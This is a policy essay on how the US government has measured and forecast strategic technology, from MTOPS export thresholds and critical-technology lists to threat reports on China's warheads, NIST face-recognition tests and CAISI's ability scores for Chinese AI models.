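Even a perfect measure of computing speed would have been a loose guide to danger. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, a sixth to a twelfth of the speed of a typical 2004 desktop. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests as well as computing power. The speed needed to design a particular weapon stays roughly constant while commercial computers get faster, so a ceiling that rises with the market will eventually exceed most military needs. The training-compute thresholds in today's AI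 laws could fail in a similar way.

Officials knew about these faults for years. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 1995 the Stanford team called MTOPS a poor basis for export control. GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all called for abolishing it between December 2000 and April 2001. But Congress had written the unit into the 1998 act, and Commerce told GAO that only a new statute could replace it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

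An international agreement introduced a new unit, the weighted teraflop, in December 2005, and the American rule adopting it, the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), took effect in April 2006. The weighted teraflop counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second and still measures peak speed. Replacing the old unit took officials a decade, during which they changed the threshold six times.

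Some experts suggested to GAO that the government could require a licence for any computer fast enough to make the Top 500, a twice-yearly public ranking of the world's most powerful computers. The ceiling for unlicensed computers would then have moved every six months without a forecast from industry or a letter to Congress. It would still have missed clusters of uncontrolled machines, and it would have followed the market even more closely than the old ceiling did.

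### Is a crude threshold better than none?

Defenders of MTOPS accepted much of this criticism but argued that, without a clear alternative, "an imperfect benchmark is better than no benchmark", as McLoughlin and Fergusson put it. Every exporter could apply the same threshold, and officials could raise it as technology advanced.

Some evidence supports the export controls. Through the notification system, the government learned who was buying high-performance computers. Between November 1997 and August 1999, it approved the export of 4,092 of them to sensitive countries, including 1,924 to China. Clusters also could not fully replace the controlled machines. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and the Pentagon concluded in an October 2001 analysis that they did not match a single high-performance machine. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer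 (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged that hardware controls were still viable, though much weaker than in the past.

But much of the information lost its value after the sale. American inspectors were supposed to check where exported computers had gone and how their owners used them, but the Chinese government decided when the inspectors could visit. In January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, although some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled.

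The defenders' reply seems right when crossing a threshold triggers a closer look and officials revise the threshold on time. American officials left the tier 3 ceilings unchanged from 1996 to 1999, and when they started raising them, they skipped most of the security analysis Congress had ordered. Those failures had more to do with how officials ran the system than with the crudeness of the number.

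### The Pentagon's list

The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Defense Department to list the technologies whose export would significantly advance another country's military. The Pentagon first published the Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980 to guide export licensing, and then widened it to cover technology developed anywhere in the world. By 2013 it had more than 500 datasheets in 20 sections, and each datasheet gave the technical values at which a technology became militarily important. At its height the list contained more than 680 documents, and about 500 experts from government, industry and universities contributed, according to the DoD Inspector General (2016).

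GAO's 2006 audit, *Defense Technologies*, found that the Pentagon's lists rarely informed export decisions. The department responded by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million, adding a search engine and updating every section at least once. In 2008 it ordered updates every two years instead of every four. In 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped updating the list. It took the public version off the internet and warned readers of the restricted version to use it only for information.

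GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reported that the main list had not been updated since 2011 and that two sections of a companion volume on emerging technologies had not been revised since 1999.

Export officials at the Pentagon, Commerce and State were the list's intended readers, but they told GAO that it was out of date and too broad for their work. Pentagon officials who reviewed export licences and foreign takeovers consulted their own networks of experts instead, although department policy was to consult the list. Other programmes did use it. The Pentagon had built it into a tool for deciding which parts of a weapon to protect against tampering, and the Defense Security Service used it to trace connections between the technologies that foreign spies were targeting. When the updates stopped, these programmes began to look for alternatives, and one started writing its own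 reference.

The users who stayed mostly needed a common way to classify technologies, which goes out of date slowly. The licensing officials needed to know what was sensitive at that moment, and they could find that out better by phone than from a datasheet up to two years old.

The budget was probably too small for a two-year cycle. More than 500 datasheets every two years means at least 250 a year, which left about $16,000 for each at the full budget and $6,000 after the cut, and that also had to cover all the programme's other costs. Lists like this tend to grow because experts see the items they add in print, but gain little from removing an item and may be blamed if it turns out to matter. Each addition makes the next update more expensive and the list harder to read.

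The legal duty to maintain the list continued after the list itself had lapsed. In July 2015 the Pentagon asked to be released from the duty. Commerce objected that the exemption would need renewing every year and could complicate the renewal of the whole act, and the duty stayed in force. The inspector general reported in 2016 that the Pentagon was relying instead on the two lists the government uses to control exports. A senior official said that new technologies were added to one of them, the Munitions List, when they became important enough to need attention, rather than on a fixed cycle.

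### The National Critical Technologies Reports

In November 1989 Congress ordered a shorter list with a wider purpose. Every two years, a panel of government officials and private experts had to name no more than 30 technologies essential to the country's long-term security or prosperity.

The White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995), an appendix to the third report, explains how the government chose the technologies. Staff started from a list of candidates and kept any that passed at least one of several tests. These included whether the technology was advancing quickly, whether an American industry needed it to compete, whether companies would invest too little without federal help, and whether it directly supported the administration's research goals, as set out in a 1994 memorandum. A technology could therefore qualify because the administration already favoured it, and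 the report could then be used to justify that preference.

In a 1991 law, Congress required the President to start from the list when choosing technologies for national strategies, according to the U.S. Code's *National Critical Technologies Panel*. President George H. W. Bush sent Congress the second report with a *Letter to Congressional Leaders* (1993) dated 19 January, his last full day in office, so any strategy based on it would have come from his successor.

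The third report had 197 pages and covered 27 technology areas. AIP's *New Report Provides Praise But Caution for U.S. Competitive Position* (1995) predicted that the Clinton administration would use the report to defend its joint programmes with industry. John Gibbons, who had left OTA to become Clinton's science adviser, called the report one of the best arguments he had seen for federal support of research with both civilian and military uses. The report had some influence, but it helped to defend a policy the White House had already chosen.

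The reports ended because Congress had put an expiry date in the law. The panel and its duties lapsed on 31 December 2000, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The cap of 30 had kept the list short but probably made it less precise, since its 27 areas together span most of modern technology.

Congress has since ordered new lists. The 2019 defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to list critical programmes and technologies and update the list every year, according to *GAO Highlights Key Tech Security Efforts—and Gaps—at DOD*. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* recommended that the Pentagon first decide how to communicate the new list to its own offices and other agencies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the National Science Foundation to identify up to ten key technology areas and review them annually, as the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing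 America's Future* sets out. SCSP, an American policy group, surveyed 78 technology lists from governments and other organisations around the world in 2022, and later found 112 that were new or updated since then, according to its *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*.

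## How accurate are annual threat reports?

Unlike lists of critical technologies, two annual reports to Congress contain predictions that can be proved wrong. The US intelligence agencies describe the main dangers facing the country in the Annual Threat Assessment. The Defense Department assesses China's armed forces in what analysts call the China Military Power Report.

### What Congress asked for

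Congress made the Annual Threat Assessment a legal requirement in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The Director of National Intelligence must send it to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February each year, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes. The report must be unclassified, but the director may add a classified annex to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the director must testify about it in public. According to FindLaw's *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, the director may discuss classified material in a closed hearing immediately afterwards.

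The public usually doesn't see the annual threat assessment until after February. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) on 8 March, 30 days after the deadline for sending the report to Congress. It released the 2026 edition on 18 March, 44 days after that year's deadline, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

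The agencies produce the assessment jointly. Tulsi Gabbard, the director who presented the 2026 edition, told a House committee that it did not represent her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). But an administration can still influence which subjects get space. In her written statement to the Senate, Gabbard (2026) cited the President's National Security Strategy and then said the assessment followed an existing "structure of priorities".

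Congress ordered the Pentagon's annual report on China's military in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) has the order printed on its cover. The Secretary of Defense must report, in classified and unclassified form, on the "current and probable future course" of China's military technology and on China's strategy over the next 20 years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense writes the report.

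The public version of the Pentagon's annual report on China's military leaves out most of the evidence for its conclusions. The 2025 edition estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos in three new fields. Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, monitors those fields with commercial satellite images and had not found enough evidence to confirm this. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications, in which case the public can't check the claim.

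The 2025 edition is also harder to use. The Pentagon now prints mostly new information, so that edition omits China's ballistic missile submarines, though Korda does not think the Pentagon has changed its view of them. Readers have to combine several years' reports to get the full picture. Some of the maps were 20 months old when the report came out.

### Counting China's warheads

Since 2020 the China report has estimated the size of China's nuclear stockpile, which outsiders can compare with earlier forecasts. The first estimate was in the low 200s of warheads as of late 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report*. The 2020 China report also forecast that the stockpile would at least double over the next decade, according to the text reproduced in Erickson's *The China Military Power Report 2020 Bookshelf*.

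| Edition | Evidence up to | Stockpile | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Late 2019 | Low 200s | At least double in ten years |
| 2021 | End of 2020 | No figure in the summary | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | 2021 | More than 400 | About 1,000 by 2030, about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | May 2023 | More than 500 | At least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Mid-2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
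| 2025 | End of 2024 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon had projected that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then estimated in the low 200s, would double over ten years. Its 2022 report estimated that the stockpile had already passed 400, so the doubling took two or three years.

Strictly speaking, the 2020 forecast was correct, because "at least double" is a minimum that only slow growth could have proved wrong. A year later the Pentagon wrote that China "may" have "up to" 700 warheads by 2027, which almost no outcome could contradict. A planner could not have learned from either wording how large a force to expect. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says of the 2020 forecast that officials had expected the stockpile to "double", leaving out "at least".

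The Pentagon may have based its minimum on what it knew about materials. In 2020 it concluded that China could at least double its stockpile without making more plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons. It had already noticed some silo construction, but in 2021 outside researchers, including Korda's team, revealed three fields with room for up to 320 launchers. The Pentagon included the fields in its 2021 edition and raised its forecast for 2030 to at least 1,000 warheads. So the next annual edition corrected a large error.

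Some of the apparent growth may be due to definitions. The Pentagon's 2020 figure counted only "operational" warheads. Korda's colleagues estimated 290 warheads for the same date, but only about 215 without those for bombers and for missiles and submarines not yet in service. By their count, the stockpile doubled in about five years, reaching about 600 by March 2025. The Pentagon had allowed twice that time, so its forecast was still wrong, but by much less.

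The yearly updates have been less useful for showing whether the buildup is slowing. China added about 100 warheads a year from 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but the Pentagon's latest figure was about the same as the year before. The Pentagon acknowledged slower production and kept its forecast for 2030. Outside estimates are no higher. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads, and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates 620, according to *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026).

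If those estimates are right, China would need to add about 85 to 90 warheads a year from mid-2026 to have 1,000 by the end of 2030, almost a return to its earlier pace. That could happen, since China has many new silos to fill, and Korda thinks the expansion so far makes the forecast increasingly plausible. But the outside estimates are a weak check on the Pentagon's, because Hans Kristensen works on both outside estimates and outside analysts use the Pentagon's report as a source.

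The 2022 edition forecast a stockpile of 1,500 in 2035, which matches growth of 100 a year from 1,000 in 2030. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2023) cautioned that the Pentagon's projections had "yet to fully materialize" and depended on many uncertain factors. The Pentagon has not repeated the 2035 figure since.

The stockpile count in the 2025 edition was almost a year old when the Pentagon published it on 23 December 2025. With a year between editions, the latest available count is 18 months old on average. A stockpile that doubles every three years grows by about 40 percent in that time, so the old count remains a reasonable guide, but an AI capability that doubles every five months grows about twelvefold.

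### How well do intelligence analysts forecast?

The warhead series covers one quantity in one country. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) used a much larger sample of forecasts, made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports.

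The researchers started with 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. They set aside 372 because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to convert into a number, 381 because the outcome was unclear, and 48 because teams had made them or data were missing. That left 1,514 forecasts. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. As a check, they both coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90 percent.

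Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

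The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Researchers tried a simple correction that kept to the unit's own scale, changing 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and 90 percent forecasts to certainty. This cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, probably because analysts are more cautious when a mistake would be more serious.

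The analysts' score was still good when the researchers included the vaguest forecasts, whose omission could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The score rose only to 0.090 when the researchers put back the forecasts with unclear outcomes, and it was 0.097 when they counted the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50 percent.

The evidence on American intelligence reports is less favourable and harder to interpret. Researchers turned passages from 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 questions with definite answers. They posted the questions on a prediction market, where analysts from several agencies bet points on future events and the price serves as a probability. Five experienced analysts also read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. On average, the market's estimates were 30 percentage points away from what happened,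 and those from the reports were 42 points away.

On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 points or more. A report that ambiguous can seem right to almost anyone, regardless of what happens.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the reports than it first appears. A later reanalysis found that readers' estimates of what a report implied closely followed their own opinions, and that the opinions they had formed before reading were about as accurate as the market. The study may therefore have measured how five people interpreted vague prose rather than the skill of the analysts who wrote it. It is still a fair test of what a policymaker gets from a report.

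Neither study includes forecasts of unprecedented events. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. An analyst judging whether a country will attack its neighbour within six months, or whether a president will win re-election, can draw on many earlier cases. The Canadian forecasts all covered about a year or less, whereas the Pentagon's 2020 forecast covered a decade and concerned a country that nobody had seen build hundreds of silos before.

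Questions about what AI models will be able to do in 12 months fall within the period the Canadian study tested, but they have few precedents. Past trends help answer them only as long as those trends continue.

Agencies also can't assume that their forecasts err in a particular direction. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, while readers of the American reports got probabilities that were far too high. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations against copying the correction before studying their own forecasts. Leaving numbers out of reports makes that study difficult and also loses information. When researchers rounded 764,448 foreign policy forecasts into coarser categories, the forecasts became systematically less informative.

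### What the assessments told Congress about AI

The agencies took AI increasingly seriously in their public threat assessments from 2023 to 2026, but their statements about it were almost impossible to check. In the 2023 edition, they warned that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading faster than governments and companies could set norms for them. ODNI published that edition six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The warning was equally true afterward, so it did not help readers understand what had changed. The agencies used much the same language in 2024.

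In the 2025 edition, the agencies came closer to a forecast when they judged that China had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The judgment includes a date, but it describes a goal, and the Chinese government had published a similar one in 2017. The agencies also did not define influence, so both China and the United States could claim to be the most influential in 2030.

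When that edition came out, in March 2025, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. By early March 2026 it was about 12 hours. Later that month the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, a claim that can't be checked until the century ends. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment, which covers its role in combat and economic competition, but notes that the agencies left out disinformation.

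The agencies may have told Congress more in classified annexes and closed hearings. But much of the evidence on what AI models can do is public, so the need to protect sources explains this vagueness less well than it would in a report on missiles. An assessment could have stated the length of task that the best model could complete and how long the best Chinese model took to catch up, then forecast both for a year later, with probabilities. Readers would then have seen the twelvefold change, and the agencies would have had a record to learn from.

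The China report, which some lawmakers want to extend to AI, shows the same contrast within a single document. The Pentagon wrote in the summary of the 2025 edition that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI. Readers can compare that edition's warhead figure with the next edition's, but they can't make a similar comparison for "accelerate".

### Looking 20 years ahead

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the agencies' senior analysts, used to publish *Global Trends*, a report that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. It came out about every four years from 1997, usually around the start of a presidential term.

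Some of its scenarios resemble later events. The 2004 edition included a fictional account of a movement that proclaimed a new caliphate, and Islamic State declared one in 2014. The 2008 edition described a pandemic of a new respiratory disease that might start in China before 2025. These matches, picked out afterwards, are weak evidence of accuracy, because the council gave neither scenario a probability and a document with enough scenarios will usually contain a match.

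The council made a firmer prediction in the 2012 edition, writing that China would probably overtake the United States as the largest economy a few years before 2030. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy was already the largest by the mid-2010s. At market exchange rates it was still much smaller in 2025, and few economists now expect it to overtake before 2030. The prediction was therefore too cautious by the first measure and too bold by the second, and the council did not specify which it meant.

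The edition due in 2025 never appeared. That August, Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the series. Her office accused the group of breaking analytic standards in its draft to promote a political agenda that ran against the President's priorities. Outsiders can't judge the accusation because the draft is not public. The legally required Annual Threat Assessment came out as usual the following March.

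### Do threat reports exaggerate?

Critics often accuse defence officials of threat inflation, meaning that they overstate a danger to win money or support. A body that reports on its rivals' strength while asking for a larger budget has an obvious motive to do so. *The Pentagon's Annual Report on China's Military Just Dropped*, a commentary in The National Interest on the 2020 edition, made this charge against senior officials in the first Trump administration. It cited the Pentagon's own estimate of China's nuclear warheads, in the low 200s, which was below outside estimates of about 300.

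Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists agreed, calling claims that China might have many more than 300 warheads completely false. They expected the stockpile to stay below 500 even if it more than doubled. But China had more than 500 warheads by May 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Continues Nuclear Buildup* (2023). The critics were probably right about the size of China's stockpile in 2019 but underestimated how fast it would grow. The Pentagon's first forecast of China's stockpile was much too low, and its figure for 2035 now looks too high.

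The report's tone changes more easily than its numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the 2025 edition departed from earlier warnings about China's buildup and emphasised President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. The stockpile estimate and the 2030 forecast barely changed. Officials have less room to adjust the message in a numerical series, because readers can ask why a figure changed.

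The prediction market study contains the best evidence of overstatement in American intelligence reports more generally. Readers took reports to imply a probability of around 50 percent in 22 estimates, but the event happened in only two cases. At around 70 percent, it happened in eight cases out of 24. But the researchers had to turn loose phrases into strict questions, so "widespread violence" might have become at least 100 deaths within a week. Events that meet such a strict test are rarer than the phrase suggests, so some of the apparent overstatement may come from the questions.

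Defenders of threat reports reply that some apparent false alarms were warnings that led people to prevent the harm. Before 2000, for example, governments and companies spent heavily on correcting the way computers stored dates. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the spending was necessary. The argument is sound in principle, but it could be used to excuse any failed warning. Defenders who use it should be able to point to an action that followed the warning and could plausibly have changed the outcome.

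Domestic problems are a more plausible cause of China's slower production than anything the United States did in response to the report. The Pentagon's 2025 edition described delays to two reactors that could make plutonium for weapons, and corruption investigations that had removed commanders of China's missile forces.

Warnings can also help bring about what they predict. Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has depended on whom its leaders see as the main adversary. If so, a warning that leads the United States to build more weapons could lead China to do the same, and the forecast would then look accurate partly because people had believed it.

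Nobody can fully separate these effects afterwards, but the wording of a forecast can reduce the problem. The Pentagon's figure of 1,500 warheads applied only if China kept up its pace. The pace fell, so the figure was neither right nor wrong. Mandel and Barnes left out the 15 percent of Canadian judgements that were similarly conditional. A more useful warning would give two probabilities, one if the government does nothing and one if it takes a specified step. Only one could be scored, but the agency could not excuse a miss by citing a response it had already allowed for.

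## Have NIST's repeated tests kept pace with AI?

NIST, the US federal measurement agency, publishes scores rather than the verbal descriptions used in the threat assessments, so anyone can compare its results from year to year. It has tested face recognition software for more than twenty years, and its AI centre, CAISI, has published evaluations of Chinese AI models since September 2025.

### How border law led NIST to test face recognition

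Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to develop, through NIST, a technology standard for checking the identity of applicants for US visas. They had to report to Congress on the standard within 18 months and every two years after that. The Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of 2002 set an earlier deadline for the standard.

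Neither law required NIST to test face recognition indefinitely. Congress wanted a standard, and NIST needed evidence to write one. In a large test in 2002, the best software confirmed the identity of 90 percent of people from indoor photographs when set to accept one impostor in a hundred. With outdoor photographs, it confirmed only 50 percent. In early 2003, NIST recommended that border officials use fingerprints together with a face image. Testing continued after that because agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security wanted the results and helped pay for them.

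NIST runs two kinds of face recognition test. In verification, the software compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. In identification, it searches a stored collection of faces, called a gallery, for a match to one photograph, as police do. The software can miss someone who is in the gallery (a false negative) or pick the wrong person (a false positive). Developers can change how close a match must be, and a stricter setting produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so NIST holds one error rate fixed and compares software on the other.

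Developers send NIST a compiled program that follows NIST's instructions for input and output, so they can keep their source code secret. NIST runs the program on its own computers against photographs from visa applications, police bookings and border crossings. It does not release the photographs, so nobody can train software on them. The test is a very large held-out benchmark, with 26.6 million photographs used in the 2018 identification test.

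At first NIST tested in rounds two to four years apart. In February 2017 it opened a continuous verification test, to which developers could submit new algorithms as they finished them, subject to a limit on how often each could submit. Identification testing also became continuous after the 2018 round. Testing algorithms when developers have new ones ready suits a fast-moving field better than testing on a date set by statute.

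### What the face tests caught and what they missed

The best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 5 percent of searches in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. The error rate fell by a fifth from 2010 to 2014. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by a factor of 20, halving about every 11 months.

Extending the 2010–2014 trend would have given an expected error rate of about 3.2 percent in 2018, 16 times the true figure. Developers had switched to deep neural networks in the meantime, and by 2018 at least 28 of them had software better than the best of the previous round. For most of those four years, police forces and border agencies that relied on NIST's latest identification report could not have learned of this improvement from it. Each round's results were accurate when NIST published them, but the four-year gap made them misleading. The continuous test fixed this.

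Continuous testing also let NIST answer new questions quickly. In December 2019 its researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported on how errors varied by race, sex and age. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In verification, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches, false positives were highest for African American women. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs mattered. The most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest differences between groups.

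The pandemic was a clearer test of NIST's speed. On 27 July 2020, less than five months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, NIST published results for 89 face-recognition algorithms on photographs to which it had added digital masks. The best algorithms, which failed on about 0.3 percent of unmasked faces, failed on about 5 percent of masked ones. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50 percent. By the end of November, NIST had published a second report on software submitted since the pandemic began, some of which handled masks much better. NIST could do this because it already had the photographs, the software and the computers. OTA took about two years to complete a typical study and could not run its own tests.

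The main test has become so easy that it no longer separates the leading algorithms. The Japanese company NEC announced in 2025 that its algorithm missed only 0.07 percent of searches in a NIST gallery of 12 million people. NIST has responded by scoring algorithms separately on harder images, such as webcam pictures, side views and photographs taken more than a decade apart. It can keep doing so because the task, finding a person from a picture, does not change.

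The results have had practical uses. NIST simulated airline boarding in 2021 and reported that the best algorithms would recognise at least 99.5 percent of passengers at the first attempt. Developers advertise their rankings. In 2022 Virginia's legislature allowed police to use only software that had found at least 98 percent of true matches on a relevant NIST dataset. A law that refers to an ongoing test can use new scores without being amended, but a threshold written into it, such as Virginia's 98 percent, stays fixed.

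However, a good laboratory score does not ensure that people will use an algorithm carefully. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition search wrongly matched him to a blurred surveillance image. The software included algorithms from two companies in NIST's 2019 study, which had come out the month before the arrest. NIST had measured the risk of false matches accurately and on time, but it has no authority over how police act on a match.

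### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI cannot copy the face tests directly, because the best AI models soon solve nearly all the tasks in any fixed set. It instead borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different exams. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI (2026) applies a simple version, treating models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

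The procedure has four steps. CAISI first gives each model *i* an unknown ability θᵢ and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ. It then assumes that the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed successes and failures. Every benchmark counts equally within its subject, or domain, and every domain counts equally in the total. CAISI then plots each model's ability against its release date.

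Under this formula, a model's odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in ability. This ratio should be the same on every task, easy or hard, so two models can be compared even if they took partly different tests. CAISI can therefore add a hard benchmark and retire an easy one without starting again, as long as enough models have taken both.

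CAISI reports ability in points, as chess federations do. A gap of *G* points means the odds differ by a factor of 10^(G/400), so a 400-point gap is a tenfold difference.

To measure the lag, CAISI fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a leading model as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first of the leading models built to reason at length before answering. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months.

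### The case of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI estimated the model's ability at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

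Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. The scores below show how CAISI and DeepSeek could reach such different estimates without either misreporting anything.

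| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
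| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by one point on a fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the first three rows. The model would look level with Opus 4.6 if a developer reported mostly science and mathematics results, but far behind if the developer reported only the first three rows.

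Training on leaked tasks may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, since it would help a model more on public tests than on private ones. PortBench, CAISI's test of translating small programs from one programming language to another, is private, and the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 keep the set CAISI used mostly private. But the gap is widest on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public collection of 285 hacking puzzles, where leaked tasks would be expected to narrow it. All three tests were also hard enough for a gap to show, since even GPT-5.5 failed more than a fifth of each.

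Only one row of the table, OTIS-AIME, shows a difference in odds of fourteenfold or more, and there the ratio is infinite because GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. On CTF-Archive-Diamond the ratio is about five. The figure of 14 could still be correct, because the percentages pool tasks that both models always solve with tasks that neither can, which shrinks the apparent gap. But the figure depends on the statistical model, so there is little reason to expect a gap of that size in any particular kind of work.

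### How long the results took

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models more than eight months after the company's R1 model came out in January 2025 and shook technology stocks. The study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. CAISI has since evaluated new models much sooner after their release.

| Model | Developer | Released | CAISI published | Days |
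|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 or fewer |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
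| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | After 28 August 2026 | More than 14 |

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but did not publish it for another nine days.

A month's delay matters less than it would in an annual report, but it still matters. If the best American models gained 460 points in the eight months by which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed them, they gained about 57 points a month, and their odds of solving a given task doubled about every two months. One month's progress would then be about twice the margin of error on a single score.

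The gaps between evaluations have added more to the age of information than the delay in any one of them. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models on 30 September and 12 December 2025, and on 1 May, 17 July and 23 July 2026. The longest gap was 140 days. Between the first and last of these dates, the latest evaluation had been out for about 52 days on average, and the model it tested was already about 35 days old at publication, so the age of information was almost three months. If capability doubles every five months, it would have grown by a factor of 1.5 in that time, compared with 5.3 for the annual report worked through earlier.

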